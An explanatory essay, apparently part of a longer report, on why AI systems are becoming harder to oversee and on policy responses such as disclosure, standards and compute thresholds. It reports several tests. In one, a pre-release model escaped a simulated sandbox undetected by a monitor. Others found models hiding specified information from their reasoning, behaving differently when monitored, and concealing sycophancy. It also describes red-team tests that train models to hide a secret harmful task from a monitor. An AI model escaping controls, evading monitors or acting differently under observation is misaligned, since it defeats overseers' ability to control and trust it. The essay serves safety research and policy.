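The institute published two reports on these changes in 2026. The first, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and other organisations. It identified four things an overseer can examine: a model's activations, its written reasoning, its actions and its messages to other AI systems. Written reasoning was the most informative for monitoring. Watching actions alone provided basic oversight when the harm was obvious from the action. Methods for reading activations were promising but too immature to replace the others.

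UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could get worse. For example, future systems might store memories as numbers instead of text, or keep changing their weights between tasks. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason without text will become dominant. The paper also warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

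The second report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), came out in December and draws on the institute's pre-release tests of new models. It concludes that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, gives several of the results. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

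Recent models were also better at leaving specified information out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to keep it out when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The experiment shows what models can do when instructed, and the report gives no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use.

In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of its runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the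 most complicated actions.

These results suggest that written reasoning remains most useful on the longest and most complicated tasks, where a concealed plan could also do the most harm. But a task now has to be longer or harder than before to force a model to write out its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* forecasts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do what companies now use it for. The institute's results make a decline likely, but they don't show that it will happen that quickly, and Anwar's results suggest that developers can reverse some kinds of decline.

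### How much an outer loop lets people see

An outer loop records the input and output of each call to the model. This record can show most of the search if the calls are simple, but a strong model may do much of the search within each call, where it isn't recorded.

Suppose a loop calls a model repeatedly to solve a mathematics problem that would take a strong student two hours, and each call returns one intermediate result. If each call can do 6 minutes' worth of the student's work without writing it down, the loop needs about 20 calls and leaves 20 results to check. If each call can do 40 minutes' worth, the loop needs only three calls and leaves three results. The code is the same in both cases, but the three results show much less of how the system reached its answer. Real problems don't divide so neatly, and the times measure difficulty rather than how long the model takes.

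However capable the model is, the loop's code can still enforce tests, spending limits and stopping rules. But a patch with a hidden weakness may pass every test and look like ordinary work, in which case monitoring actions alone won't reveal the weakness. In OpenAI's experiments, monitors with access to only actions and outputs did far worse than monitors with access to the reasoning. Extra compute also helped monitors more when they had that access.

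Building a loop from many calls to a weaker model can make it more readable, and is close to what Christiano recommended, but this approach probably has limits. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* argues that just training a small model to reason at length is unlikely to force enough of its reasoning into text. It instead proposes an architecture that varies how much computation it uses, and trains the model to put its reasoning into text where possible.

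Many companies now use one model to monitor another, so the monitor's judgement matters as well. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says the monitor is typically another frontier model, which reads both actions and reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored. Good behaviour under a monitor is therefore weaker evidence of what a model will do without one.

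Written reasoning can still leave out what determined the answer. OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, but monitors did very badly on an evaluation of whether reasoning revealed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The models were also less frank with the user than in their reasoning. After a follow-up question, monitors learned less from the model's answer alone than from its answer and reasoning together.

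### Disclosure, standards and purchasing

If readable reasoning costs a company money and mainly benefits other people, competition alone may supply too little of it. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes this as a coordination problem. Developers might all prefer that everyone keep readable architectures, but each fears losing business to one that doesn't. A voluntary agreement may be enough if the "monitorability tax", the added cost of keeping reasoning readable, is small. If it is large, companies will have more to gain by breaking the agreement, and governments may need domestic rules or an international agreement with ways to check compliance.

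In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published voluntary advice that developers should prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, "all else equal", until other methods can provide similar insight. But competition matters most when another architecture has an advantage, and the advice includes no guidance on how much performance a developer should give up.

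After the reports about Astra's architecture in September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote, "I want to prevent a race into unmonitorability", TNW reported. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI’s Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). The Forum's advice is much weaker than such a standard, which would have to specify what companies must measure and what they must do when a model falls short.

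A standard could limit architectures, set a minimum score for monitorability, or do both. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* includes an argument for doing both, on the ground that monitorability tests alone will make systems look safer than they are. Each rule would catch some failures that the other misses. A limit on architecture is easier to apply before training starts, but it misses the effects of better pre-training. A minimum score covers those effects, but a model may reason more openly in a test than in actual use.

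Disclosure is less demanding for companies, and would let customers, researchers and governments see whether any company is starting a race. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) has three parts. Companies would report, with outside verification, how much unwritten reasoning and communication their architectures allow, using opaque serial depth or another suitable measure. They would regularly publish evidence of how monitorable their models are and let outside experts run their own tests. They would also publish a policy on how much monitorability they are willing to give up for performance.

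The reports would cover internal research models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This matters because a company can abandon an unreadable design more easily before it has built a product on it. Outside experts could interview employees without necessarily seeing the architecture, and employees would have a way to report false statements to the experts.

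Redwood also describes tests that would try to make the monitor fail. Researchers would give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then check whether it can complete the harmful one without the monitor noticing. They would first tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to conceal what it is doing. These tests would show how bad monitoring could get, while tests of normal behaviour show only how well it works when nobody has tried to defeat it.

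Even accurate reports on depth could miss dangerous skills that one model picks up from another. Sheffield and colleagues point out that if a developer trains an ordinary model on text from a model that reasons without writing, the ordinary model could inherit such skills, including hiding messages in its own reasoning, although its depth would remain low. They therefore want companies to disclose when they train on the output of models that reason without writing.

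Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI has published monitorability evaluations and reported Astra's decline. According to draganover, it has also published how perplexity relates to the length of tasks its models can do without written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, which cover how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour and how much the reasoning helps them do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

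Large customers could also make readable reasoning a competitive advantage. A government or bank could refuse to buy an agent unless independent auditors can inspect its reasoning after an accident. A company that had saved money by abandoning text would lose those sales, and the monitorability tax would become a cost of entering that market. The auditors could keep the reasoning confidential, which would avoid most of the risk of copying. A law could apply the same condition to every seller. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) supports the principle behind such a law, arguing that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

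### Why limits on training compute miss search

Some of the best-known rules for advanced AI instead depend on how much compute a developer used in training. The European Union's AI Act applies stricter duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The United States set a reporting threshold of 10^26 in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. MIRI's proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for those above 10^22, and prohibit post-training runs above 10^23.

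Training compute is a convenient measure because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training begins. But that number stays the same when somebody later makes the model more capable by giving it more search. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold, and another business builds an outer loop that uses 1,000 times the usual inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, the system could perform like a model trained with about 10^27 operations, even though the business has done no training. The developer may not know that the loop exists.

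In practice, the gain would often be smaller, because extra tokens eventually stop helping. Ruiloba Portilla therefore concluded that training thresholds remain useful. But that analysis did not measure repeated sampling followed by selection, the kind of search that benefits most from a reliable checker. Thresholds may therefore work fairly well for ordinary chatbots but badly for a loop that looks for software flaws, where a program can test each attempt.

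Regulators could count inference compute toward the threshold, but the same model would then exceed it for some customers and not others. In the Forethought essay, Ord considers a compromise that would also cover models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if developers have trained them to benefit from large amounts of inference. Ord thinks this would help but make the rule more complicated and its boundaries less clear.

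Developers can also get round a threshold by using search to produce training data for a new model of similar size. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI capability has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, although the estimates vary enormously. As that cost falls, producing good training data by search gets cheaper too. A rule that counts only the compute used in the final training run would miss the search, so the AI Act's recitals also count compute used to generate synthetic data before release.

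Rules on compute could also affect whether reasoning stays readable. A limit on training compute alone gives developers a reason to use smaller models that think for longer, which OpenAI found easier to monitor. But it also gives them a reason to loop their models' layers, if looping gets more out of each unit of training compute. A limit on inference compute would discourage long written reasoning, because every token would count towards the limit, and would favour designs that reach the same answer with less computation and no text.
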